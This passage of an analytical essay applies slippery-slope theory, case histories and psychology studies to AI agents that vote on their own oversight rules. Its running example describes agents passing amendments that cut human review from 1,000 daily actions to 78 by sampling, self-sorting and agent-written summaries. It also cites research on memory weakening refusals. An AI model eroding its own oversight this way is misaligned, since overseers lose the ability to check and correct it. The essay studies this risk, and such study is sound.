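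A series of rules can lead people to accept a broader principle than any one of them supports. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, and the right of publicity, which lets celebrities control the commercial use of their names, doesn't apply to news reports. Each law has its own limits, but both let the government stop people from using words or images by making them somebody's property. Volokh suggests that each new law reinforces this shared idea but does little to reinforce the limits, which would explain why some people readily accept property rights in collections of facts.

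All five amendments share the idea that a human needn't look at every action in full, but each has its own limit. One applies only to cheap actions, for example, and another only to requests that no reviewer answers. An agent that learns what is normal by reading the current rulebook would encounter the shared idea five times and each limit only once.

Writing the limit into the amendment helps, but a later voter may accept the exemption and still find its limit arbitrary. If payments under $100 can go ahead without approval, it is hard to explain why a $120 payment can't.

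An exception can also weaken the case for the rest of the rule. In 1999 Vermont defended its ban on same-sex marriage partly by arguing that it could prefer to have children raised by a mother and a father. The state's supreme court answered that the legislature had removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples three years earlier, so the state could hardly claim to have such a policy. The court ordered Vermont to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. It also cited the state's hate-crime law. In 1994 a Louisville newspaper had dismissed the idea that such a law could lead to acceptance of gay marriage as "arrant nonsense". Similarly, agents that have voted to treat a reviewer's silence as approval would find it awkward to argue later that a human must see every large payment.

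### Making B look moderate

Adopting a first step, A, can change which options voters compare with a later step, B. At first the main choices might be no handgun ban (0), a ban on small, cheap handguns (A) and a ban on all handguns (B), which makes B the extreme choice. Once A is law, people may stop discussing 0 and start discussing a ban on all firearms (C), so B becomes the middle choice.

This matters if people are drawn to middle options, a tendency psychologists call extremeness aversion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* cites an experiment in which shoppers split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, shoppers preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

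Whitman and Rizzo think smoking bans followed this pattern. Banning smoking on aeroplanes and in workplaces was once the compromise between doing nothing and banning it much more widely. After those bans became normal, banning smoking in restaurants and bars became the compromise. By 2007 some Californian towns had banned it on pavements and beaches, where the original argument about smoke in enclosed spaces no longer applied.

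In the company's assembly, reviewing only a sample of actions would look drastic compared with full review. After three amendments, it could look like a sensible compromise between the current rule and no routine review. A supporter of sampling might even propose abolishing review, with no hope of winning, just to give voters a more extreme option to compare it with.

### Giving A credit it didn't earn

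Voters also judge a rule by what happens after they adopt it, and they can misjudge its effects. If crime falls after a new gun law, people may credit the law and ask for a stricter one, even if crime was already falling because the population was ageing. Volokh calls this an erroneous evaluation slippery slope. He thinks the risk is greater when the first rule's benefits are easier to measure than its costs, or when the people who evaluate the rule also pushed for it.

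Weakening oversight rules also reduces the number of mistakes reported. Suppose that 20 of the company's 1,000 daily actions are faulty and that reviewers notice half the faults in the actions they review. Under full review, they report ten faults a day. After the first amendment they review only 600 actions and, if faults are equally common in the rest, report six. Reports have fallen by 40 per cent, which looks like an improvement to anyone who sees only the reports, but the agents make as many mistakes as before and the number that get through has risen from 10 to 14. By the fifth amendment, reviewers report fewer than one fault a day.

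Customers would complain about some of the missed faults, which would partly correct the record. The agents might also really have improved, perhaps because the company installed a better model in the same month. The assembly could then credit the amendment with the new model's effect. Volokh advises opponents of B to negotiate over how to evaluate A while A is still under debate, when they have more influence.

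Changing one's mind after seeing A work isn't always a mistake. Volokh gives the example of people who oppose a broad market in human organs until they see a limited one do well, which he says some would call learning and others desensitisation. In his view, someone who opposes B can still reasonably support A if they doubt their own judgement about B and are fairly confident that any evidence good enough to persuade other voters would persuade them too. The humans who depend on an oversight safeguard should therefore ask whether they would see the same evidence as the agents. If the evidence comes from summaries the agents wrote, the humans may have no good way to tell whether the agents have learned something or are mistaken.

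### Small-change tolerance

Small-change tolerance, unlike the slopes described so far in this group, doesn't require voters to form a new opinion of B. They may hardly think about B at all. Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles, which are so rare that most people don't own one or know anyone who does. Nobody claims that the ban would do much to reduce crime or restrict gun owners. He expects most people to be indifferent, and thinks this is rational because they have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on large questions.

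When a change is small, indifferent voters may save effort by following whichever politicians, newspapers or experts they generally trust. They might not do this if someone proposed banning dozens of common guns at once. Later steps can also get less news coverage than the first, even though more is at stake by then, because journalists prefer a new subject to the sixth or seventh step in an old one.

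Some voters object to a small change but don't want to look petty or extreme. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh explains that this can start a slippery slope when opponents worry about their reputation and supporters don't. Supporters keep proposing small steps, and opponents let them through. Legislators also have to make concessions to get what they want elsewhere, and small points are the easiest to concede.

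These mechanisms can tighten rules as well as loosen them. Deferring to trusted institutions helps whatever changes those institutions want, and apathy helps whichever side cares more. Agents that have to wait for human review notice the delay every day, but the accidents that review prevents go unseen and may not have harmed those agents anyway. If the delayed agents care strongly and the rest hardly care, small cuts to review will tend to pass.

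How small the five amendments look also depends greatly on whether a voter compares each one with the rule now in force or with the original rule.

| Amendment | Daily reviews left | Cut from the rule in force | Cut from the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt cheap actions | 600 | 40% | 40% |
| Let a request pass when no reviewer answers | 360 | 40% | 64% |
| Let an agent sort the requests | 216 | 40% | 78% |
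| Review only a sample | 130 | 40% | 87% |
| Review summaries instead of full records | 78 | 40% | 92% |

Suppose a voter rejects any amendment that cuts review by more than half. If it measures each cut against the rule in force, it votes for all five. If it measures against the original 1,000, it accepts the first and rejects the second, which would leave 360. Even with a stricter limit of 10 per cent per cut, a voter that measures against the rule in force would accept 25 such cuts in a row, which would leave 72 reviews. A voter that applies the original limit and always compares with 1,000 never accepts fewer than 500, however small the steps are.

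The proof that slippery slopes can't happen among single-peaked voters doesn't cover a voter with a moving baseline, because this voter has no fixed ranking of the options. It accepts a move from 1,000 to 600 and then from 600 to 360, but it would reject a direct move from 1,000 to 360. The amendment to 600 therefore makes a vote for 360 possible, which makes this a slippery slope and not only an accumulation of small changes.

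If amendments need seven votes out of ten, four agents that remember the original rule can block the second amendment. But they would have to explain why they oppose a 40 per cent cut after accepting one of the same size a month earlier, and they might look unreasonable. An agent that joins after the third amendment and reads only the current rulebook wouldn't know the original rule, because it would find only the current figure of 216 reviews.

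Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), describe a similar process in decisions based on precedent. They imagine cases on a scale from 0, where some action is clearly wrong, to 1, where it is clearly right, and count two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A judge allows the action in a case at 0.95, then in a similar case at 0.9, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1. The judge wrongly assumes that if the first case resembles the second and the second resembles the third, the first must resemble the third. If the first cases had instead been ones where the action was clearly wrong, the same reasoning would have led the judge to forbid it almost everywhere.

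The same drift could widen an exemption for "routine" actions without another vote, since each decision about what is routine can differ only slightly from the last.

Small steps can also make a large change harder to achieve. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, Volokh considers voters who hate every tax increase. A government that wants to raise a tax from 20 to 40 per cent might do better with one big fight than with ten fights over 2 points each. People may also lose interest in small reforms if each one achieves little. He claims only that opposition to a series of small changes is sometimes weaker than opposition to a single large one.

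### Political power and momentum

In a political-power slope, an earlier decision, A, changes who has influence over the vote on a later one, B. Volokh imagines a population in which half own guns. The owners oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and the non-owners support one by 75 to 25, so the ban fails with 52.5 per cent against it. The legislature then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers. Over the years the share of owners falls to 40 per cent. Opinion within each group has not changed, but opposition to the ban is now 47 per cent (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25), so the ban passes.

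The most obvious way to shift influence in an agent assembly is to change who may vote, such as by giving votes to copies of existing agents. But influence can also shift among people who have no vote. Human reviewers know best what review catches, and they have a reason to defend it. Each amendment that reduces their work also reduces the company's need for them, so fewer of them may be around to object to the next amendment. Volokh notes that new programmes similarly create their own supporters. For example, parents who receive school vouchers will want larger ones.

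Momentum depends on how strong a movement seems. Suppose 210 members of the US House of Representatives support gun registration and 225 oppose it, some only because they fear the National Rifle Association, and the association then loses a fight over a milder gun law. Its members may be as numerous and angry as before, but legislators now have some evidence that it is easier to beat than they thought. If eight opponents change sides, registration passes by 218 to 217. Volokh concludes that opponents of B may sensibly oppose even a harmless A when A's supporters also want B, though he admits this can seem ill-mannered.

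Agents don't face re-election, so they would need some other reason to join the winning side for a momentum slope to occur among them. The power version doesn't require such a reason because it depends on the number of votes on each side.

### Are slippery-slope arguments fallacies?

Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) distinguishes the "instant case", an acceptable decision that people face now, from the "danger case", an unacceptable one that they may face later. The usual objection to slippery-slope arguments is that if there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, people can use it when the danger case arrives. The law professor Rick Hills, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, calls such a stopping place a "conceptual ledge" and thinks there are plenty of them.

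Volokh replies that other people may not stop at A, a possibility he builds into his broad definition of a slippery slope. He adds that a slippery-slope argument is useful only to someone who sees a difference between A and B, since anyone who thinks them equally good or equally bad doesn't need it. Whitman and Rizzo similarly question the "we" in the claim that we can do the right thing now and resist the wrong thing later, because the people who decide later may not be the ones who decide now. In an assembly of AI agents, the later decision-makers might be newer models that didn't exist when A passed.

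Whitman and Rizzo also borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between lines that people can reasonably defend and lines that hold in practice, which often differ. For example, "review everything except low-risk actions" is a reasonable rule, but people can argue indefinitely about what counts as low-risk. Violations are easy to spot under the rule "review everything", though it may be excessive.

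American courts have sometimes extended a decision to areas that judges had said it would not affect. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives, relying heavily on the privacy of marriage. Three justices wrote that the decision in no way interfered with laws against sexual misconduct, and they quoted with approval a passage that listed homosexuality among the things a state could forbid. During the hearing, Justice Byron White had suggested that abortion was a rather different problem. Within eight years the court had used the decision to support a right to contraceptives for unmarried couples and then, with White dissenting, a right to abortion. In 2003 it used the same decision to strike down laws against gay sex.

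Volokh admits that the first decision may not have caused the later ones, since changing attitudes to sex could have produced them all. He also gives an example of a predicted slippery slope that did not happen. In 1872 a Tennessee court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that the state would otherwise have to accept incest and harems. American courts now recognise interracial marriages and have easily distinguished them from harems.

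Eric Lode's *Slippery Slope Arguments and Legal Reasoning* (1999) argues that courts are more exposed to slopes of this kind than legislatures, because judges reason by analogy and want every line they draw to be defensible. *Living on a Slippery Slope* quotes Lode's more general claim that people tend to treat closely related cases alike, even when they are logically distinct. Whitman and Rizzo agree that courts are at greater risk, but add that legislatures often avoid hard choices by passing vague laws and leaving others to interpret them. An assembly of agents may act as both legislature and court, voting on a rule's text and then deciding what it covers.

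Rizzo and Whitman see slippery slopes as leading from one argument to another. In their example, a professor allows make-up exams only to students with a doctor's note. A student whose great-aunt has died argues that the note is meant to identify people with a good reason for missing the exam, and that a death in the family is a good reason. If the professor agrees, he has accepted a theory about what the rule is for, and students with weaker excuses can appeal to it. Predicting a slope therefore requires knowing how the people in charge reason and which arguments they are likely to accept. Comparing the texts of A and B isn't enough to predict a slope among AI voters.

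Economists might object that sensible voters would foresee B and count it against A from the start. Rizzo and Whitman discuss this objection, which has less force in a group, because a voter who foresees B can still lose to others who don't. They also consider the objection that slippery-slope arguments unfairly favour today's values, since whoever eventually adopts B will presumably think it good. This should give little reassurance to a person who is confident that B is bad, and even less to the humans who rely on a safeguard if it is the agents who will have changed their minds.

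*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. It argues that they rely on people's failure to keep to distinctions, but that people are also bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. If people accept the good ones, they will end up accepting the bad ones, so they shouldn't use any. This is a reasonable warning against vague alarm, but it also predicts what people will do, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other slippery-slope argument.

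That evidence is hard to collect because a slippery-slope argument can prevent the outcome it predicts. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people persuaded that A will lead to B may reject A, and then nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

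## Evidence from human experiments and constitutional history

A laboratory study can avoid the problem of predictions that prevent themselves, because the experimenter decides who takes the first step. Psychologists have run few such studies on slippery slopes. *And the next thing you know* (2025), a paper on ideological differences in slippery-slope thinking, identifies only a few lines of empirical research into the psychology behind it. The study most closely related to small-change tolerance has also lost the support of one of its authors.

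### The penny jars

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people who check others' work accept a false statement more readily when it has become false by small steps. In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve estimates of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for those who had seen the jump.

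The payments make this result hard to interpret. Approvers earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far out. Approving an inflated $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents. Some participants may have known the estimate was wrong and taken the gamble. Gino and Bazerman varied the payments in later studies to find out whether money explained the effect.

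| Study | People | What approvers were paid for | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Taking part | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

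The difference shrank but didn't disappear when participants had nothing to gain from approving. In the second study, participants stopped approving after 12 rounds and gave their own estimates, with payment for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated that the jar held $11.14 on average, and the others estimated $10.23. The gradual rise had apparently shifted their beliefs by about a dollar, while the estimates they were asked to approve had risen by four. Participants seem to have partly changed their minds about the jar and partly become more willing to approve estimates they doubted.

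The third study looked for signs that people were failing to notice the problem. Participants who saw the gradual rise spent 5.6 seconds on each decision, compared with 7.4 seconds for the others. They also came up with fewer words related to dishonesty when completing fragments such as "FR___", which could become "fraud" or "fruit".

Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper's claims in February 2025. In a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe where their joint data came from, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original result. According to the website, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. If the results were sound, they would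 be good evidence for small-change tolerance, since each participant seems to have compared an estimate with the previous one.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of fraud in her research (GBH News, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). She denies committing any academic misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). The blog posts that set off the affair concerned later papers, so the failed replication is a more direct reason to doubt this one. A single failed replication can't prove that there is no effect, but the four original studies can't be checked. The 28-point gap in the first study is therefore not a reliable estimate, and neither is any particular smaller number.

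Even a successful replication would have limited relevance to amendments. Nobody told the participants how much money was in the jar, so an estimate that crept upwards could change their idea of what $10 in pennies looks like. A voter who can read that daily reviews have fallen from 1,000 to 216 can compare the two figures directly. Estimating the money in the jar is more like judging the quality of a summary, which could get slightly worse each month without anyone having a number to compare.

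*The Slippery Slope* (2015) studies people's own misconduct. It reports that moral disengagement, in which people find ways to excuse what they are doing, can make them behave less ethically over a series of gradually increasing indiscretions. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites it as evidence that gradual change encourages people to excuse themselves more than abrupt change does. However, someone who votes for a looser rule may not think there is anything to excuse, whereas someone who cheats has a personal reason to make excuses.

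### Accepting one case moves the boundary

A better-supported result concerns vague categories. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave students at Cardiff University a made-up problem about land in Finland, where the government protects an area from building if it has an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Students learned that areas with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, and that areas with 224 and 259 had. Half also learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and the other half learned that an area with 218 had. Thirty students then had to decide whether an area with 179 species should qualify.

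When the extra area had 194 species, 11 out of 15 students said yes to an area with 179. When it had 218, none of the 15 did. The difference follows from whether the extra area or the nearest failure is closer to 179. The nearest failure, at 149, is 30 species away. An extra area with 194 is only 15 away, so the area with 179 looks more like the areas that qualified. An extra area with 218 is 39 away, so the failure is closer.

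This design is close to the comparison needed to distinguish a slippery slope from mere accumulation, because different people judge the same case B after different versions of A. The groups were too small to establish the size of the effect, but a split of 11 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. The design also favored a strong effect, since the students knew nothing about Finnish wildlife and had no stake in the answer, so they could only compare numbers. People with firm views about B would presumably shift their judgment less.

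The students had to guess what "unusually high" meant to the government, so it was reasonable to treat a decision to protect an area with 194 species as evidence. The experiment therefore tests something like the is-ought heuristic, in which people treat an existing rule as evidence, together with the drift in precedent that Rizzo and Whitman describe. A group of agents that exempts "routine" refunds from human approval could drift in the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that a $100 refund is routine and a $500 refund isn't. A $390 refund is closer to $500 than to the accepted cases if the largest accepted refund is $200, but closer to the accepted cases if whoever applies the rule has already accepted one of $320. An exemption for refunds below $100 leaves much less room for this, since an agent would have to propose a new figure and win a vote on it.

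The other 30 students in the experiment read a warning from a housing association that protecting the extra area would lead to protection for the area with 179 species. They gave this argument an average rating of 4 when the extra area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They seem to have recognized when protecting one area was more likely to lead to protecting the other. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report similar results from further experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. People found a slippery-slope argument stronger when its beginning and end were more alike, and when they were more confident that both belonged in the same category.

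These ratings also count against the claim in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that people can't tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. In another of the 2006 experiments, 60 students rated warnings on four topics, including identity cards and euthanasia. Corner and colleagues varied whether the text described a plausible route to the bad outcome, and how bad the outcome was. Students found the warnings more convincing when the route was plausible and when the outcome was worse, as they should. But an argument may persuade students for good reasons and still be wrong about what voters will do.

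### Small requests before large ones

Salespeople have long believed that someone who agrees to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, tested this "foot-in-the-door" technique on residents of Palo Alto, California. In their first experiment, a caller asked housewives to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing household products. Of those who had received no earlier call, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before.

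In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. About 17 per cent of people agreed when this was the only request, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Among people who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful, about 47 per cent agreed, even though a different visitor had brought the petition and signing it gave them no reason to want the lawn sign.

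Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing led people to see themselves as people who help with such things. This attitude-altering mechanism, unlike the ones Volokh describes, works through a person's own action. It would affect agents that voted for A but not those that voted against it. That could still matter, since a slope needs some voters who support A and originally oppose B, such as the three cautious agents who wanted both a human reviewer and a risk scorer.

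Later research found a much weaker effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, combined the earlier studies and concluded that the effect was repeatable but small. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Meta-analyses have generally put the average correlation at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to raising agreement from 42.5 to 57.5 per cent, far less than the jump from 17 to 76 per cent in Palo Alto. Burger (1999), reviewing the same literature, argued that several processes operate at once and that some make people less likely to agree, for instance because they feel pushed.

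A shift of 15 points could easily decide a close vote, but agreeing to a request differs from voting. The residents had to answer a stranger, on the telephone or at the door, and may have found it awkward to refuse. A voter can reject an amendment without disappointing anyone in particular, especially in a secret ballot.

### Hungary after 2010

Real assemblies have sometimes removed their own limits. In April 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its ally won about 53 per cent of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, just over the two thirds needed to amend any part of the constitution. Writing a new constitution was meant to be harder, because since 1995 parliament had needed a four-fifths majority to approve the rules for drafting one. The coalition that introduced this requirement held more than two thirds of the seats itself, and meant the requirement as a promise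 not to write a constitution alone.

In July 2010, Fidesz used its two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament to repeal a four-fifths requirement for setting the procedure for drafting a new constitution. It then wrote one without the opposition, which parliament adopted in April 2011 with 262 votes. Four fifths would have been 309, but the old requirement covered only the drafting procedure, and two thirds was always enough to adopt the result. The repeal was also one of many changes. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Disabling the Constitution*, count twelve amendments to the old constitution in the government's first year.

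The four-fifths rule had the same weakness as Talmon and Shapiro's example of a group that needs fewer votes to change a threshold than to meet it. Changing the rule did not itself require four-fifths, so the rule could restrain only a majority that was willing to follow it. The opposition held 123 seats and would have needed six defectors from the governing side to keep the rule in place.

Hungary is less clearly an example of a slippery slope in Volokh's sense. Repealing the four-fifths rule made the new constitution easier to write, as in a cost-lowering slope. But the same members of parliament, under the same leaders, voted for both, and the parties that lost the vote on the repeal could see what would follow. If the majority already intended to write a constitution alone, the repeal was part of that plan, and it didn't lead anyone who opposed the outcome to support it.

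A political-power slope fits some of the later events better. Parliament changed how it nominated constitutional judges, took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws, and then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Each change made the court less likely to stop the next one. Parliament also rewrote the electoral law. In 2014 Fidesz and its ally won 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number needed for two thirds, with about 45 per cent of the list vote. The new law probably helped, but so did a divided opposition. The old system had also favoured the winner, giving 68 per cent of the seats for 53 per cent of the vote.

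When foreign critics objected to a Hungarian law, the government often replied that some respectable democracy had the same one. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of Hungarian law, accepts that this was often true but argues that ordinary provisions can combine into a system unlike any in the countries they came from. She adds that reviewers using a checklist of institutions will miss this because they examine each provision separately.

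Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and gave wide powers over judicial appointments to the head of a new office, whom parliament elected by a two-thirds vote. The lower retirement age would not look strange on its own, and plenty of countries let an official or a politician choose judges. But together, the two measures removed close to a tenth of the country's judges at once and let an official chosen by the governing majority select their replacements. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the sudden cut in the retirement age was unlawful discrimination, but by then many of the senior posts had gone to other people.

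Scheppele's argument is about how laws accumulate, and it doesn't require one law to make the next more likely. It applies directly to the five amendments that reduce daily reviews from 1,000 to 78. Someone who checked each amendment against common practice could find respectable precedents for sampling, automated sorting and summaries without ever asking what happens when agents choose the cases, draw the sample and write the summaries.

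### Assisted dying in Canada and Oregon

Assisted dying is the standard subject of slippery-slope arguments, and the long records of Oregon and Canada support different conclusions. Oregon's voters approved a law in 1994, and it came into force in 1997. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the criminal ban in *Carter v Canada* in 2015, and parliament passed a law in 2016.

| Rule | Canada, 2016 | Canada, 2021 | Oregon, 1997 | Oregon, 2023 |
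|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | Natural death reasonably foreseeable | No such requirement | Six months or less to live | Six months or less to live |
| Who gives the drug | Clinician or patient | Clinician or patient | Patient | Patient |
| Waiting period | 10 days, with exceptions | None if death is foreseeable, otherwise at least 90 days | 15 days | 15 days, unless the patient is likely to die sooner |
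| Residence | Eligible for Canadian health care | Eligible for Canadian health care | Oregon residents | No requirement |

People who see a slippery slope in Canada's assisted dying law can point to a 2019 ruling. A Quebec court held that limiting assisted dying to people whose death was foreseeable was unconstitutional, partly because the limit discriminated against others who suffered just as much. The federal government did not appeal, and parliament removed the limit in 2021. The court's reasoning closely resembles the equality slope in Volokh's Dutch example, in which each exemption makes the remaining distinction look unfair. After a two-year delay, the 2021 law would also have admitted people whose only condition was a mental illness.

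On the opposing reading, the widening in 2021 owed nothing to the law of 2016. In *Carter*, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition that caused intolerable suffering, and it did not require them to be dying. Kay Carter, whose family brought the case, had a painful spinal disease that was not terminal. On this view, parliament passed a narrower law than the court had asked for, and the Quebec judge restored the original scope. Parliament has also postponed eligibility based on mental illness, first to 2024 and then to 2027, which would be surprising if each step made the next one easy.

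The growth in assisted deaths in Canada is not conclusive evidence of a slippery slope. Canada recorded 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5 per cent of all deaths. The patient's natural death was foreseeable in more than 95 per cent of these cases, so most of the growth came from people who would have qualified under the 2016 rules.

Oregon's assisted-dying law has kept its core criteria for more than 25 years. Patients must be adults, capable of making the decision, expected to die within six months, and able to take the drug themselves. Supporters treat this as proof that a legislature can take a first step and stop. Critics reply that the state has shortened the waiting period for some patients and dropped the residence requirement, and that annual deaths under the law rose from 16 in 1998 to 376 in 2024. Some also argue that doctors have stretched the meaning of "terminal" to cover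 patients who would live longer if they accepted treatment. If they are right, the boundary moved in practice while its wording stayed the same, similar to what happened with the students who judged Finnish land.

Two differences suggest why Oregon's law might be more stable than Canada's. Oregon's rule contains a number, six months, while Canada's depended on a phrase that doctors and courts had to interpret. Canada also had a constitutional right that judges could extend, whereas the US Supreme Court declined in 1997 to recognise one. This second difference fits the view of Lode and of Whitman and Rizzo that courts are more prone to slippery slopes than legislatures. But Canada and Oregon differ in many other ways, including their health systems and political cultures, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

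### What history can't settle

Books and articles about slippery slopes overrepresent cases in which the feared outcome occurred, because people seldom write about first steps that led no further. Suppose legislatures take 100 first steps and 20 lead to the feared outcome. If scholars write about 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, readers will find slopes in 15 of 19 cases, or 79 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The judgment in which a Tennessee court predicted that interracial marriage would lead to legal incest is still known because the court published it. Most mistaken predictions were probably forgotten along with the debates in which people made them.

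A researcher could avoid this by listing every first step of a given kind before looking at what followed. For assisted dying, the list would include all the American states that copied Oregon, not just the countries that make the news. The findings would still depend on when the researcher stopped counting, since a study of Canada in 2018 would have recorded a stable law.

A complete list would show how often B follows A, but not whether A caused B. Growing support for personal choice at the end of life, for example, could have produced both Canadian laws. Whether B went further than A also depends on the starting point, since B went further than the Canadian law of 2016 but arguably no further than the 2015 judgment.

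Historians can get somewhat closer to a cause by studying the people who changed sides. Their letters, speeches and judgments from before and after A are more useful than the sequence of laws. The Quebec judgment is fairly good evidence of this kind because the judge had to give reasons, and in them treated the line drawn in 2016 as unfair. But a judge who disliked that line might have rejected a different one on other grounds.

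## How AI voters differ from human voters

The mechanisms that Volokh and others describe depend on ordinary traits of human voters: they have little time for politics, remember how things used to be, make up their own minds to some extent, and cannot be copied. AI agents differ on all of these points. Researchers have measured several of the differences, but mostly in tasks other than voting on rules.

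### Memory

A language model starts each session without information from earlier ones unless someone gives it a record. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fact in the prompt, the text a model receives, lasts only for that session. Changing what the model has learned requires further training, called fine-tuning. Agents with long-term memory usually store notes outside the model, and the software adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

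An agent that keeps no notes between votes can't grow used to a series of looser rules, but it also can't compare the current rule with earlier ones. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of agents that amend the constitution of a simulated society, the prompt for proposing amendments contains the current constitution and a summary of the society's results, but no earlier versions of the constitution. An agent voting from a prompt like this would show small-change tolerance even if it paid full attention, because it wouldn't know what the earlier rules were. The is-ought heuristic doesn't need memory either, since the rules already adopted are in the prompt.

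Notes that include the original rule and the reasons for it would solve this problem, but they would also give an agent more to read before it votes, which can change its views. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral, safety and political questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent. Across six models, reading long political texts changed between 6.7 and 27.2 per cent of positions, and doing their own research online changed at most 10.8 per cent. Model answers vary somewhat between runs, so the smallest shifts may mean little. An assembly that debates its amendments and stores the debates would expose its voters to both arguments and long texts.

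An agent's memory can affect its safety even when the contents have nothing to do with safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent write down lessons from its programming tasks over three rounds. With those lessons in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent before. *SEABench* (2026) objects that the study doesn't trace the failures to particular changes in the agent or rule out other causes. A fall of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the presence of extra text in the prompt may have mattered more than what the lessons said.

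If memory changes how agents behave, repealing an amendment may not undo its effects. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a model a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The model built up memories under the new description before Tallam restored the old one. On a scale of decisiveness, its answers scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks, and another model scored the answers. In a follow-up with two other models, the memories were unrelated technical questions and answers, yet the models' responses stayed far from where they began. Tallam accepts that the follow-up result could come from adding any text to the prompt, rather than from a lasting effect of the changed description.

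Retraining would be harder to reverse than notes, which people can read and delete. If a company trained its next model on the assembly's past votes, the new voters might treat the looser rules as normal without any record of why. Shao and colleagues followed models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had generated, and the models' scores on a safety test declined gradually over 200 training steps. The study did not test training on past votes.

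### Attention

In Volokh's account, indifferent voters ignore small changes because they would rather spend their time on something else. This indifference should matter much less among agents, which can read an amendment in seconds. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) therefore proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that could read and vote on every bill. It argues for the idea but does not test how well the delegates would read.

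Agents can also write amendments with little effort, so there may be many more of them. An assembly that wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmful proposals would make about one such mistake a decade if it received ten of them a year, but about ten a year if it received 1,000. Supporters can also reword a rejected amendment and try again. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions would pass 64 per cent of the time. How many extra proposals agents would write is unknown.

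More proposals also mean more text, and models handle long texts less well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 to 96,000 words), the median accuracy loss was 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at up to a million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, and some then fell abruptly. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

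*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models performed worse on longer inputs even when they retrieved everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes older research in which models did worst with information in the middle of a long input, although those models date from about 2023.

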